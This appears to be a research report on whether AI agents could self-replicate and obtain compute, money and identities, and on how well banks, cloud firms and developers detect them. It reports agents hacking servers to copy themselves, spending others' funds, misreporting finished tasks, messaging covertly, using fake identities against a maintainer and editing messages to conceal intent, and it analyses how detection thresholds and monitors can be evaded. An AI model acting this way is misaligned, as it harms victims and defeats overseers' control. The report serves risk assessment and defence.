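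The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *RepliBench* announcement says that identity check represented access to the traditional financial system. The simulated cloud sign-up required only email and text message confirmation. If real providers work the same way, cloud companies largely rely on banks to verify their customers' identities. That safeguard is missing when the host accepts cryptocurrency or a person lends the agent a payment card. AISI says the models would face significant barriers "without human enablers".

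AISI simulated banks and cloud companies where it could, so its tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what real companies would let them do. No published study seems to measure how often real cloud providers turn away AI agents that apply on their own.

Some of the failures may also be weak evidence that the models lack ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, stop early despite instructions, or refuse to continue once they noticed that the setting was simulated. A model that refuses in a test might also refuse in real life, which would be reassuring, but retraining could change that.

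AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially with later models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows rapid progress overall. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without being caught. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

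*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a companion piece from the AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate itself outside the test, or that it would try. AISI built the benchmark mainly to support the inference that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself. This inference gets weaker with every task that models learn to do. AISI does not seem to have published newer replication scores in 2026, and models have advanced a good deal since the summer of 2025, so the 60% figure is probably too low for today's best models.

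### Taking machines instead of renting them

An agent that breaks into other people's computers needs neither money nor an account. Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested this in a study released in May 2026. The researchers gave models a harness and told them to break into computers with planted security flaws, transfer a model's files and start a working copy. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had to copy themselves, while the GPT and Claude models had to install Qwen because their own weights are not public.

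Success rates varied a lot, as Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*:

| Model that attacked | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine. The researchers stopped the run after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

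The 81% figure, which has attracted the most attention, describes only the first step of a chain. After Claude installs Qwen on a computer, Qwen carries out the next attack, and it succeeds less often. If each step succeeded a third of the time and each copy had only one try, a chain would complete three steps about 4% of the time. A copy that could keep trying would do much better, needing about three suitable targets for each new copy, but the copies would still have to spread faster than defenders removed them.

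The models' rapid improvement is harder to dismiss. Within about a year, the success rate for self-replication rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to an outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told the Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

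Several security experts think this goes much too far. The researchers told the models to replicate and supplied the tools, so the models did not decide to do it on their own. The targets were also deliberately weak. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's researchers themselves stressed that real networks are often better protected.

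O'Reilly's objection became somewhat weaker in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's real systems. But breaking in was only the first part of what Palisade's models did.

Another objection is that model weights are large files. One of the experts in Live Science mentions a weight file of about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company that monitors its network could notice the traffic. Older computer worms are tiny by comparison. The receiving machine also needs a specialised processor, as Rohlf pointed out. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself this way at present because it needs too many resources.

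This argument is good for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and it copied itself more reliably than the larger Qwen did. An agent could accept a less capable model in exchange for many more places to run, but it would then be worse at everything else it had to do, including earning money and staying hidden.

Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to automate ordinary break-ins. That is probably the more likely danger for now, so the first AI systems to spread this way may do so because a person wants them to.

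### Rules on who may rent

The United States has been trying to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers since January 2021. Donald Trump's executive order of 19 January gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, according to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*. The department did not publish its proposal until January 2024.

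The proposal would require providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address, and the names of any beneficial owners. *Cloud Services Compliance*, by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, describes further duties to monitor and report on foreign users. Public comments closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the status as "processing consultation", and in May 2026 AGORA still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted.

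A 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but no final rule followed. Some writing on AI policy nonetheless treats the checks as already required. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, says the order imposed them.

Cloud companies opposed the idea from early on. The Record reported that they objected to the cost and argued that sophisticated attackers would easily fool them with false identification. The second objection seems right about foreign intelligence services, but it was less convincing about AI models in early 2025, since those in AISI's test failed even a simple check. A person with a real passport, hired by either, would pass.

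The proposal also left a gap by covering only foreign customers. Software has no nationality, so an AI agent that signed up through an American person or company would have been a domestic customer. This gap matters more for AI agents than for the Russian and Chinese hackers the proposal's supporters had in mind.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a binding rule on renting compute. The rule targets Chinese companies that cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips but have been renting them in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around limits on shipping the chips themselves.

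According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain data centres. It covers any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau, China or certain other countries. Exporters must also find out what checks the data centre makes on who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell an exporter, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

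This is a serious identity check, and it covers data centres outside the United States. But a data centre only has to find out which country a customer's owners come from, not whether a person is directing the customer's computers. A memberless company of the kind Bayern described might cause some confusion because it has no owners to report, but a company with a willing human owner in an approved country would not.

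The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier said its export regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which it has not done.

Other controls are narrower. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China only if the buyer checks its customers, to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Many of the rented chips are in Malaysia. The country's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government would then know how much compute a data centre has but not who is using it.

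### Why large purchases are easier to see

The threshold in the November rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran one copy of a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, a customer could run about 750 agents before reaching it. An agent that needs only one rented processor is far below the scale the rule was meant to cover.

One percent of reported losses to business email compromise could pay for roughly 3,400 copies, which at one chip each would use more than four times the threshold number of chips. The rule would apply only if the customer also had owners in one of the listed countries and used a single data centre or several that work as one. But the threshold gives an idea of the size at which governments start to take notice.

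Large amounts of compute are easy to notice for physical as well as legal reasons. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven, which is too little to attract attention. The chips in a cluster of 750 need over half a megawatt, before cooling, and the operator has to arrange that with a power company. Few firms sell chips of this quality, so a seller will also notice a large order and can refuse it.

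Nvidia already acts as a gatekeeper in this way. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. But this control is imperfect, since some of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom was using.

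Gatekeepers can know about a large purchase of computing hardware and still not stop it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. These imports were a visible sign of the chip rentals in Southeast Asia, yet the rentals went on for years before the US government acted, partly because it was unclear whether they broke any rule.

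Researchers have proposed ways to track compute more closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody is gathering large numbers of them in an undeclared cluster. Sensors could also measure whether a data centre's chips use more power than the declared work requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up how much each customer uses:

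compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of processors

One processor with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, performs about 10^21 operations. A customer with 10,000 such processors can perform about 10^25 in the same time. Any threshold low enough to cover a customer with one processor would also cover many students and small businesses.

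Providers would send these totals to the government or to auditors twice a year. That is frequent enough to detect a company building up a large cluster, but an agent could rent a server for a month and stop using it before the next report.

A customer could also spread its work over several providers, so that none of them sees an unusual total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore says the audits would probably need a system for providers to share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the same problem and adds that cloud companies' records leave out privately owned processors.

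Most of these proposals deliberately leave out small users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding as much as possible of the compute that could not support a large training run, to keep costs down and spare people with personal computers. This exclusion is sensible if the danger is a company or a country secretly training a powerful model, but it does not help against an agent that already has a model and only needs to run it.

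An agent could easily spread a thousand copies of a model across a hundred hosts, because each copy can work alone. Training a leading model is much harder to divide, since thousands of processors have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. An agent that stayed small and scattered could therefore avoid most controls on compute, but it would struggle to train a more capable successor. It would have to either wait for somebody else to release a better open model or assemble the kind of cluster that sellers, power companies and export officials are most likely to notice.

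## How well gatekeepers detect people who hide their identity

An AI agent that used too little compute for anyone to notice would still have to deal with banks, employers or firms that set up companies, and one of them might realise something was wrong. There is hardly any direct evidence on how often that would happen, but much more on people who hide their identity. Researchers have tested thousands of gatekeepers by writing to them as would-be customers, and American prosecutors have described how North Koreans held remote jobs under other people's names.

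### Asking for an anonymous company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant claimed to want a company for ordinary reasons, such as limiting liability and paying less tax, and asked which identity documents the firm required. International rules require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, but in practice they usually can do so only if the firm that formed the company collected those documents.

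Nearly half of the replies (48%) did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government document with a photo, and 22% did not ask for any identification. In the American part of the experiment, only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Firms in tax havens were much stricter. On average, a customer would have to write to about 25 of them before one offered to set up a company without identification, compared with 12 firms in developing countries and about eight in rich ones. Since poorer countries did better than richer ones, the cost of enforcing the rules probably isn't the main obstacle.

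The researchers also varied how risky the customer looked, and chance decided which firm received which email. These are the results for the mainly non-American sample, as shares of all emails sent:

| Who seemed to be asking | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant from a low-risk country such as Norway | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
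| A consultant on government contracts from a country known for corruption | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| A consultant to Muslim charities from a country linked with terrorism | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |

Firms demanded certified identification less often from the customer who looked corrupt, mostly because fewer of them answered him. Findley and colleagues found this worrying, but among the firms that replied, 34% wanted certified documents from the low-risk customer, 33% from the one who looked corrupt and 37% from the one who might be financing terrorism. So the firms that noticed a risk tended to ignore the email, and the rest asked for much the same documents as usual.

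Most failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms outside the American sample that had never replied, 91% ignored that too. But the non-response rate was 13 percentage points higher in the terrorism case, and that difference must be due to the email itself, which suggests that roughly one firm in eight quietly screened the customer out.

An AI agent would have no reason to look like a terrorist. If firms decide independently, an applicant who emailed 25 of them at the low-risk rate of 8.7% per email would have about a 90% chance of at least one offer without identification (1 − 0.913^25). At the terrorism rate, it would take 41 emails for the same chance. Screening that makes each firm harder to fool therefore adds very little protection when the applicant can easily write to the next one. However, the researchers never bought a company,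 and some firms that made offers might have asked for documents later.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, describe a second round in 2020 and 2021. Firms made an offer without requiring identification in response to 10% of approaches, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, and demanded certified documents in response to 5.6%, down from 9.7%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real. But governments had spent much of that decade tightening the rules on company ownership, and these results show no sign that the checks improved. The new public registers of owners did not require proof, and one entry in Britain's register listed the owner as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

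### Asking for a bank account

Banks are larger than these firms and much more heavily regulated, so one might expect them to do better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed real companies in several countries and emailed internationally connected banks to ask them to open accounts for the companies. Some of the companies were from places associated with corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were from Australia and New Zealand. The amount of business reported for the company also varied between emails.

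The banks hardly distinguished between risky and ordinary customers, and larger sums of money did not make them more eager or more careful. Findley, Nielson and Sharman called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk in a 2021 draft, but the abstract they later published with their data is a better guide. It describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects.

Two findings in the draft of Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) matter for AI agents. Only about 23% of 15,563 emails received a reply, close to the rate for a harmless test message. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, so the banks that sent them might have accepted the passport of whoever was representing the company.

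The researchers think banks behave this way because their staff follow standard procedures rather than judging each customer individually. A standard procedure could be a serious obstacle for an AI agent without human help. If a bank asks every applicant for a passport, an applicant without one fails even if nobody at the bank suspects anything. The same procedure is much weaker against an agent that has hired a person with a genuine passport, because that person meets the requirement.

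The experiment covers only the first exchange of emails, and banks may ask for more information before they open an account. It also doesn't measure how well banks monitor accounts afterwards.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and the money goes to their government and its weapons programmes. This is a closer parallel to an AI agent doing remote work under a false name.

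In April 2026, a federal court in Boston sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. The two New Jersey men had helped North Korean tech workers get jobs using other people's identities. According to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026), the scheme ran from around 2021 to October 2024, used the identities of at least 80 Americans and placed workers at more than 100 companies. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, mentions an earlier case in Arizona that affected 300 companies. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes a third case, in which a man in Kyiv sold stolen identities that got workers hired at 40 companies.

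Prosecutors announced the most recent cases on 13 October 2026. In September, officers had searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas, homes where people keep employers' laptops so that workers abroad appear to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department (2026), they seized about 187 devices, and the FBI reported that 14 people had been charged and two arrested. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the two men are accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Some of those companies hired the workers despite their own expertise in cybersecurity.

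Public accounts show how long the schemes lasted, but not how long each employer went without noticing. Income per company gives a rough idea. The Wangs' scheme earned about $50,000 per company, and the one announced in October earned about $43,000. Assuming the jobs paid $100,000 a year, these averages would equal about five or six months' pay for one worker. The same averages could result from a few workers staying for years and many lasting only weeks, and some companies may have hired more than one worker.

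The employers probably had little reason to look closely, because they were getting the work they paid for. The companies in the Wang case reported at least $3 million in losses, which Help Net Security lists as legal fees, repairs to computer networks and related damage. Most of that seems to be money spent after they discovered the deception. A more serious harm was that someone overseas had access to a defence contractor's files, including export-controlled data, for several weeks in early 2024.

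Employers also relied on checks that other firms said they had done. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. Cloud companies seem to rely on banks in a similar way. In both cases, an applicant who passes one weak check can get past several gatekeepers.

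### The people who helped

The workers could not have done this without people in the United States. The Wangs and their associates kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes and set up shell companies to receive the workers' pay. They collected nearly $700,000, about a seventh of what the scheme earned for North Korea.

That is expensive for an AI agent with thin profits. An agent that cost $135 a day to run, like those in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, would have to earn about $157 a day to break even if a helper took a seventh of its income. An agent doing freelance work on its own server would not need anyone to look after a laptop, but it might still need someone to pass an identity check.

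Helpers are also the easiest members of a scheme to find and punish, because officers can search their homes. In May 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reported the seventh and eighth sentencings of such helpers in five months. The people they work for are much harder to reach. AFP's *US jails men over IT worker ploy funding North Korea weapons* reported that eight others charged alongside the Wangs were outside the country and still at large.

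Press accounts of the Wang case do not explain what first gave the scheme away. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said that close coordination between companies and law enforcement was central to the Texas searches, which suggests that some employers had noticed something and reported it. Once investigators find a helper, they can find the workers connected to every laptop in the house. A report from one employer can therefore expose workers at many companies that suspected nothing.

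All of these are cases that somebody detected. They prove that people can hold remote jobs under false identities for a long time, but they don't show what share of such workers get caught, because nobody knows how many there are.

### How much of the money comes back

People who doubt that financial checks work often point out how little criminal money the authorities recover. In the Wang case, for example, Kundu reports in *Two New Jersey men jailed for helping North Korean IT workers* that the authorities had recovered about $400,000 of the $600,000 the two men had to forfeit. The $400,000 is about 8% of the $5 million the scheme earned, and it came out of the helpers' own earnings. Fortune (2025) reports that in another case, a judge ordered a helper named Chapman to forfeit $284,000 that was due to go to North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged them.

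Estimates for crime as a whole are much less reliable than figures for a single case. Authorities know roughly how much they have seized, but the total amount of criminal money is close to a guess. If they seized $1 billion in a year, that would be 2% of a $50 billion total but 0.2% of a $500 billion total, so the published percentage would depend mostly on which total the estimator chose. Findley and colleagues similarly object to judging the rules by prosecutions or sums seized, since neither measures how many violations went unnoticed.

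A low share would not prove the checks useless either, because checks also impose costs, such as the $700,000 that went to the Wangs' group, and may deter people who would otherwise have tried to evade them. *Global Shell Games* offers some evidence that gatekeepers themselves can be deterred. When the emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure rules, offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of approaches. Mentioning penalties from the Financial Action Task Force made no clear difference elsewhere, apparently because firms pay more attention to an authority they expect to hear from.

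It is less certain that prosecutions deter helpers. Officers found more than 40 suspected laptop farms in one state after several years of well-publicised prosecutions, although there might have been more farms without those cases.

### Why a good test can produce mostly false alarms

Even a gatekeeper that looked hard for independent agents would have trouble if they were rare. In an invented example, a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to independent agents. Its test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, which would make it a very good test.

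The test flags 90 of the 100 agents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, or 9,999 innocent customers. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112.

If an investigator spends half an hour on each alarm, the whole list takes about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. That is about 56 hours for each agent found. The investigator would also clear about 111 innocent customers for every agent, and might reasonably start to expect the next one to be innocent too. If that expectation led the investigator to clear half the agents, the company would catch only 45 for the same hours of work. The company could instead freeze every flagged account automatically, but almost everyone it locked out would be an innocent customer.

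A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if it measured something different. It would leave 81 agents and about 100 innocent customers flagged, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be correct. If both tests measured typing speed, for example, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

The company could also automatically ask each flagged customer for a live identity check. This saves investigators' time but annoys customers. If 5% of the innocent ones left, the company would lose about 500 customers to find at most 90 agents. A bank worried about fraud losses might accept that, while a cloud company that earns money from every account might not.

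Delegated access makes the problem worse. Suppose 50,000 of the accounts belong to people who let their own AI agents use them, and the test works by recognising software. It will also flag about 45,000 of those accounts, and only about one in 600 flagged accounts will be run by an independent agent. To tell delegated agents from independent ones, the company has to investigate the account's owner, rather than its behaviour, and find out whether a person is responsible for the software.

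The same test would be much more useful if independent agents became common. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to independent agents and none to delegated agents, the test would catch 9,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms. So independent agents would be hardest for gatekeepers to detect early on, when there were still few enough to remove.

### How software differs from a person in hiding

In some ways, people are easier to deal with than AI agents would be. Police can arrest a person and offer a lighter sentence in return for information about accomplices, and both Wangs pleaded guilty. An agent has no prison sentence to avoid, and its other copies can keep running after one is shut down. But if investigators obtain an agent's server, they may learn more from it than they would from a person. Many agents keep written notes and records of their commands, which could identify other accounts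 without a confession.

An AI agent could also be harder to keep out because many copies of it could apply for jobs at once, whereas North Korea needs a trained person for each job. A check that works well enough against a few hundred human impostors may therefore be inadequate against so many copies.

But copies of the same agent may share turns of phrase or working hours, so one confirmed case can help investigators narrow their search of the million accounts. Suppose they find 300 accounts that share its habits, and 60 of them are copies. One in five suspicions would then be correct, compared with one in 112 before.

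Shared habits are less useful for identifying copies of an AI if thousands of honest customers use the same commercial model, because their agents will have many of the same habits. Ling and colleagues had this difficulty with payments between wallets, where payments made by genuine software looked much like fake trading. Investigators would need evidence specific to one group of copies, such as a shared source of money.

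Finally, officials put unusual effort into pursuing North Korea's workers because those workers finance a hostile government. On the day the Wangs were sentenced, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about several other people allegedly involved. An AI agent that broke into a defence contractor might get similar attention, but few police forces would look hard for one that paid its server bill by writing product descriptions.

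## How quickly unauthorised AI activity has been noticed

The impostors in those experiments and court cases were all human. Some direct evidence about software has emerged since the spring of 2026, as AI agents have repeatedly taken data, accounts or money without authorisation and the organisations running them have published dates for the incidents. The fastest case was noticed within about a day, and the slowest took three months. The victim noticed first in two of the five main cases, and the organisation running the agents noticed first in the other three. No bank, cloud company or other outside gatekeeper appears to have raised the alarm in any of them.

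Each of the agents was working for a developer or a testing body, usually in a training run or an evaluation, so an accountable organisation could switch the agent off after learning what was happening.

### Cases that OpenAI found in its own records

On 26 June 2026, a research model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain and had no coins to pay the network's fees. It paid them with test coins, which had no market value, from a wallet it had no right to use. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later.

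The model had reported the task as finished without mentioning where the money came from, so a supervisor who read only its final report would not have noticed anything wrong. According to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, OpenAI found the case after expanding its internal monitoring that month. Nobody has identified the wallet's owner, and OpenAI has not published the amount. There is no report of a repayment, and the owner may still not know that the money was taken.

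In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent read parts of non-public program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

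Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

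That is 88 days in all. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. For at least another 29, OpenAI knew about it and the Australian government did not. The last five passed after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later and then needed several days to confirm the flaw. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI took "way too long". The notification did take too long, but better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved even more time than a prompt email.

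Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request.

### Hugging Face and a German wiki

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from initial access on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

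Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on 13 July, so the company must have detected it around 11 July, at about the time it began. That was quick compared with the other cases, but the agents did most of the damage in less than a day.

OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. This activity had played no part in the attack, but staff investigating it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that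 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that it already had. The two companies only then realised they were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to find the same kind of activity in a cybersecurity evaluation, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

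The monitoring tools had worked two weeks before the attack, but people misjudged what the tools had found. The same could happen at a gatekeeper such as a bank if its software correctly flagged an account and an employee decided the account was harmless. OpenAI's staff also knew they were dealing with AI agents, which a bank often would not.

Afterwards, Hugging Face replaced stolen passwords. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems, rebuilt the affected servers and locked away the research model. A stolen password stops working once it is replaced, but copied code remains usable.

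A less serious episode began on 24 May, when OpenAI agents started leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the pages, but backup pages appeared in response. Visitors from OpenAI's network first looked at the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The moderator had been unable to get rid of the agents, whereas Hugging Face had a security team that could cut off the agents' access.

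*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki for weeks. The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. How soon outsiders hear about an agent's behaviour may therefore depend on which department learns of it.

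### A maintainer who refused

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of one of its cybersecurity exercises with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in ten of the runs they also acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

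In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

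AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind, and found no resulting harm.

In these cases, the maintainer came closest to being a gatekeeper who refuses entry. Like the mail services that stopped Bottleneck Labs' agents for sending spam, the maintainer did not need to know that software was responsible, because the code itself was bad. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

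Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included an unauthorised action, compared with one run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task as intended.

### Who noticed, and how soon

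| Case | Began in 2026 | Who noticed first | Time until noticed | What people undid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | A moderator | One to four weeks | Deleted the pages |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | Closed the portal |
| Test-coin wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | 91 days | No repayment reported |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | About a day | Replaced passwords and rebuilt servers, but could not recall copied code |
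| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI | Up to three days | Removed accounts and files with GitHub's help |

The fast detections came from people or tools watching a system while the agents were active. OpenAI found the two slowest cases by reviewing old records. In both, the agent had left everything working normally, so nobody outside had an obvious reason to look. An agent that quietly rents a server and pays its bill would resemble the wallet case much more than the attack on Hugging Face.

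The outside companies whose services the agents used did little to detect them. GitHub hosted the false identities, but AISI reports telling GitHub about the agent's activity and does not suggest that GitHub had already noticed it. During the Hugging Face attack, agents kept files in a customer's account at an outside storage company from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the account later, and its report does not indicate that the storage company had been suspicious. The agents were using the customer's password, so the company's records showed their activity as the customer's.

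The public record may understate how well gatekeepers such as cloud companies detect unauthorised AI activity. A cloud company that closes a suspicious account after an hour has no reason to announce the closure and may never learn that an AI agent was using the account. Developers know which agents are theirs and are under pressure to publish, so their discoveries make up most of the record.

### Why these delays may be too short

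All of these agents ran on systems that kept detailed logs, so OpenAI could reread what an agent had done and, often, what it had written while reasoning about the task. In the wallet case, the model had written down its doubts about whether it had permission. A bank or a cloud company has no such logs for an agent that somebody else runs, and an independent agent has no developer to search its logs three months later. If the wallet model had been running on a rented server, the case might never have been discovered.

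Reading an agent's reasoning is also a poor way to detect unauthorised activity when the agent does not know it is doing anything wrong. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation by Irregular, a security testing company, in which a model broke into a real website. The fictional target shared its name with a real internet address, and a mistake had left the test connected to the internet. The model apparently thought the site was part of the exercise. OpenAI says Irregular reported the incident on 29 July but does not give the date of the break-in, so the delay is unknown.

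The table can only include cases that somebody noticed. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on other escapes from test environments, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the agents mostly escaped to report that they had finished a task. That made them easy to find, but an agent that escaped for another reason might go unnoticed.

Undetected cases may also make later ones harder to detect. Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that an automated grader that misses an agent's cheating during training rewards the agent, making similar cheating more likely. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour. Over many training runs, a grader that penalises only the cheating it detects could favour agents that cheat in ways it does not detect.

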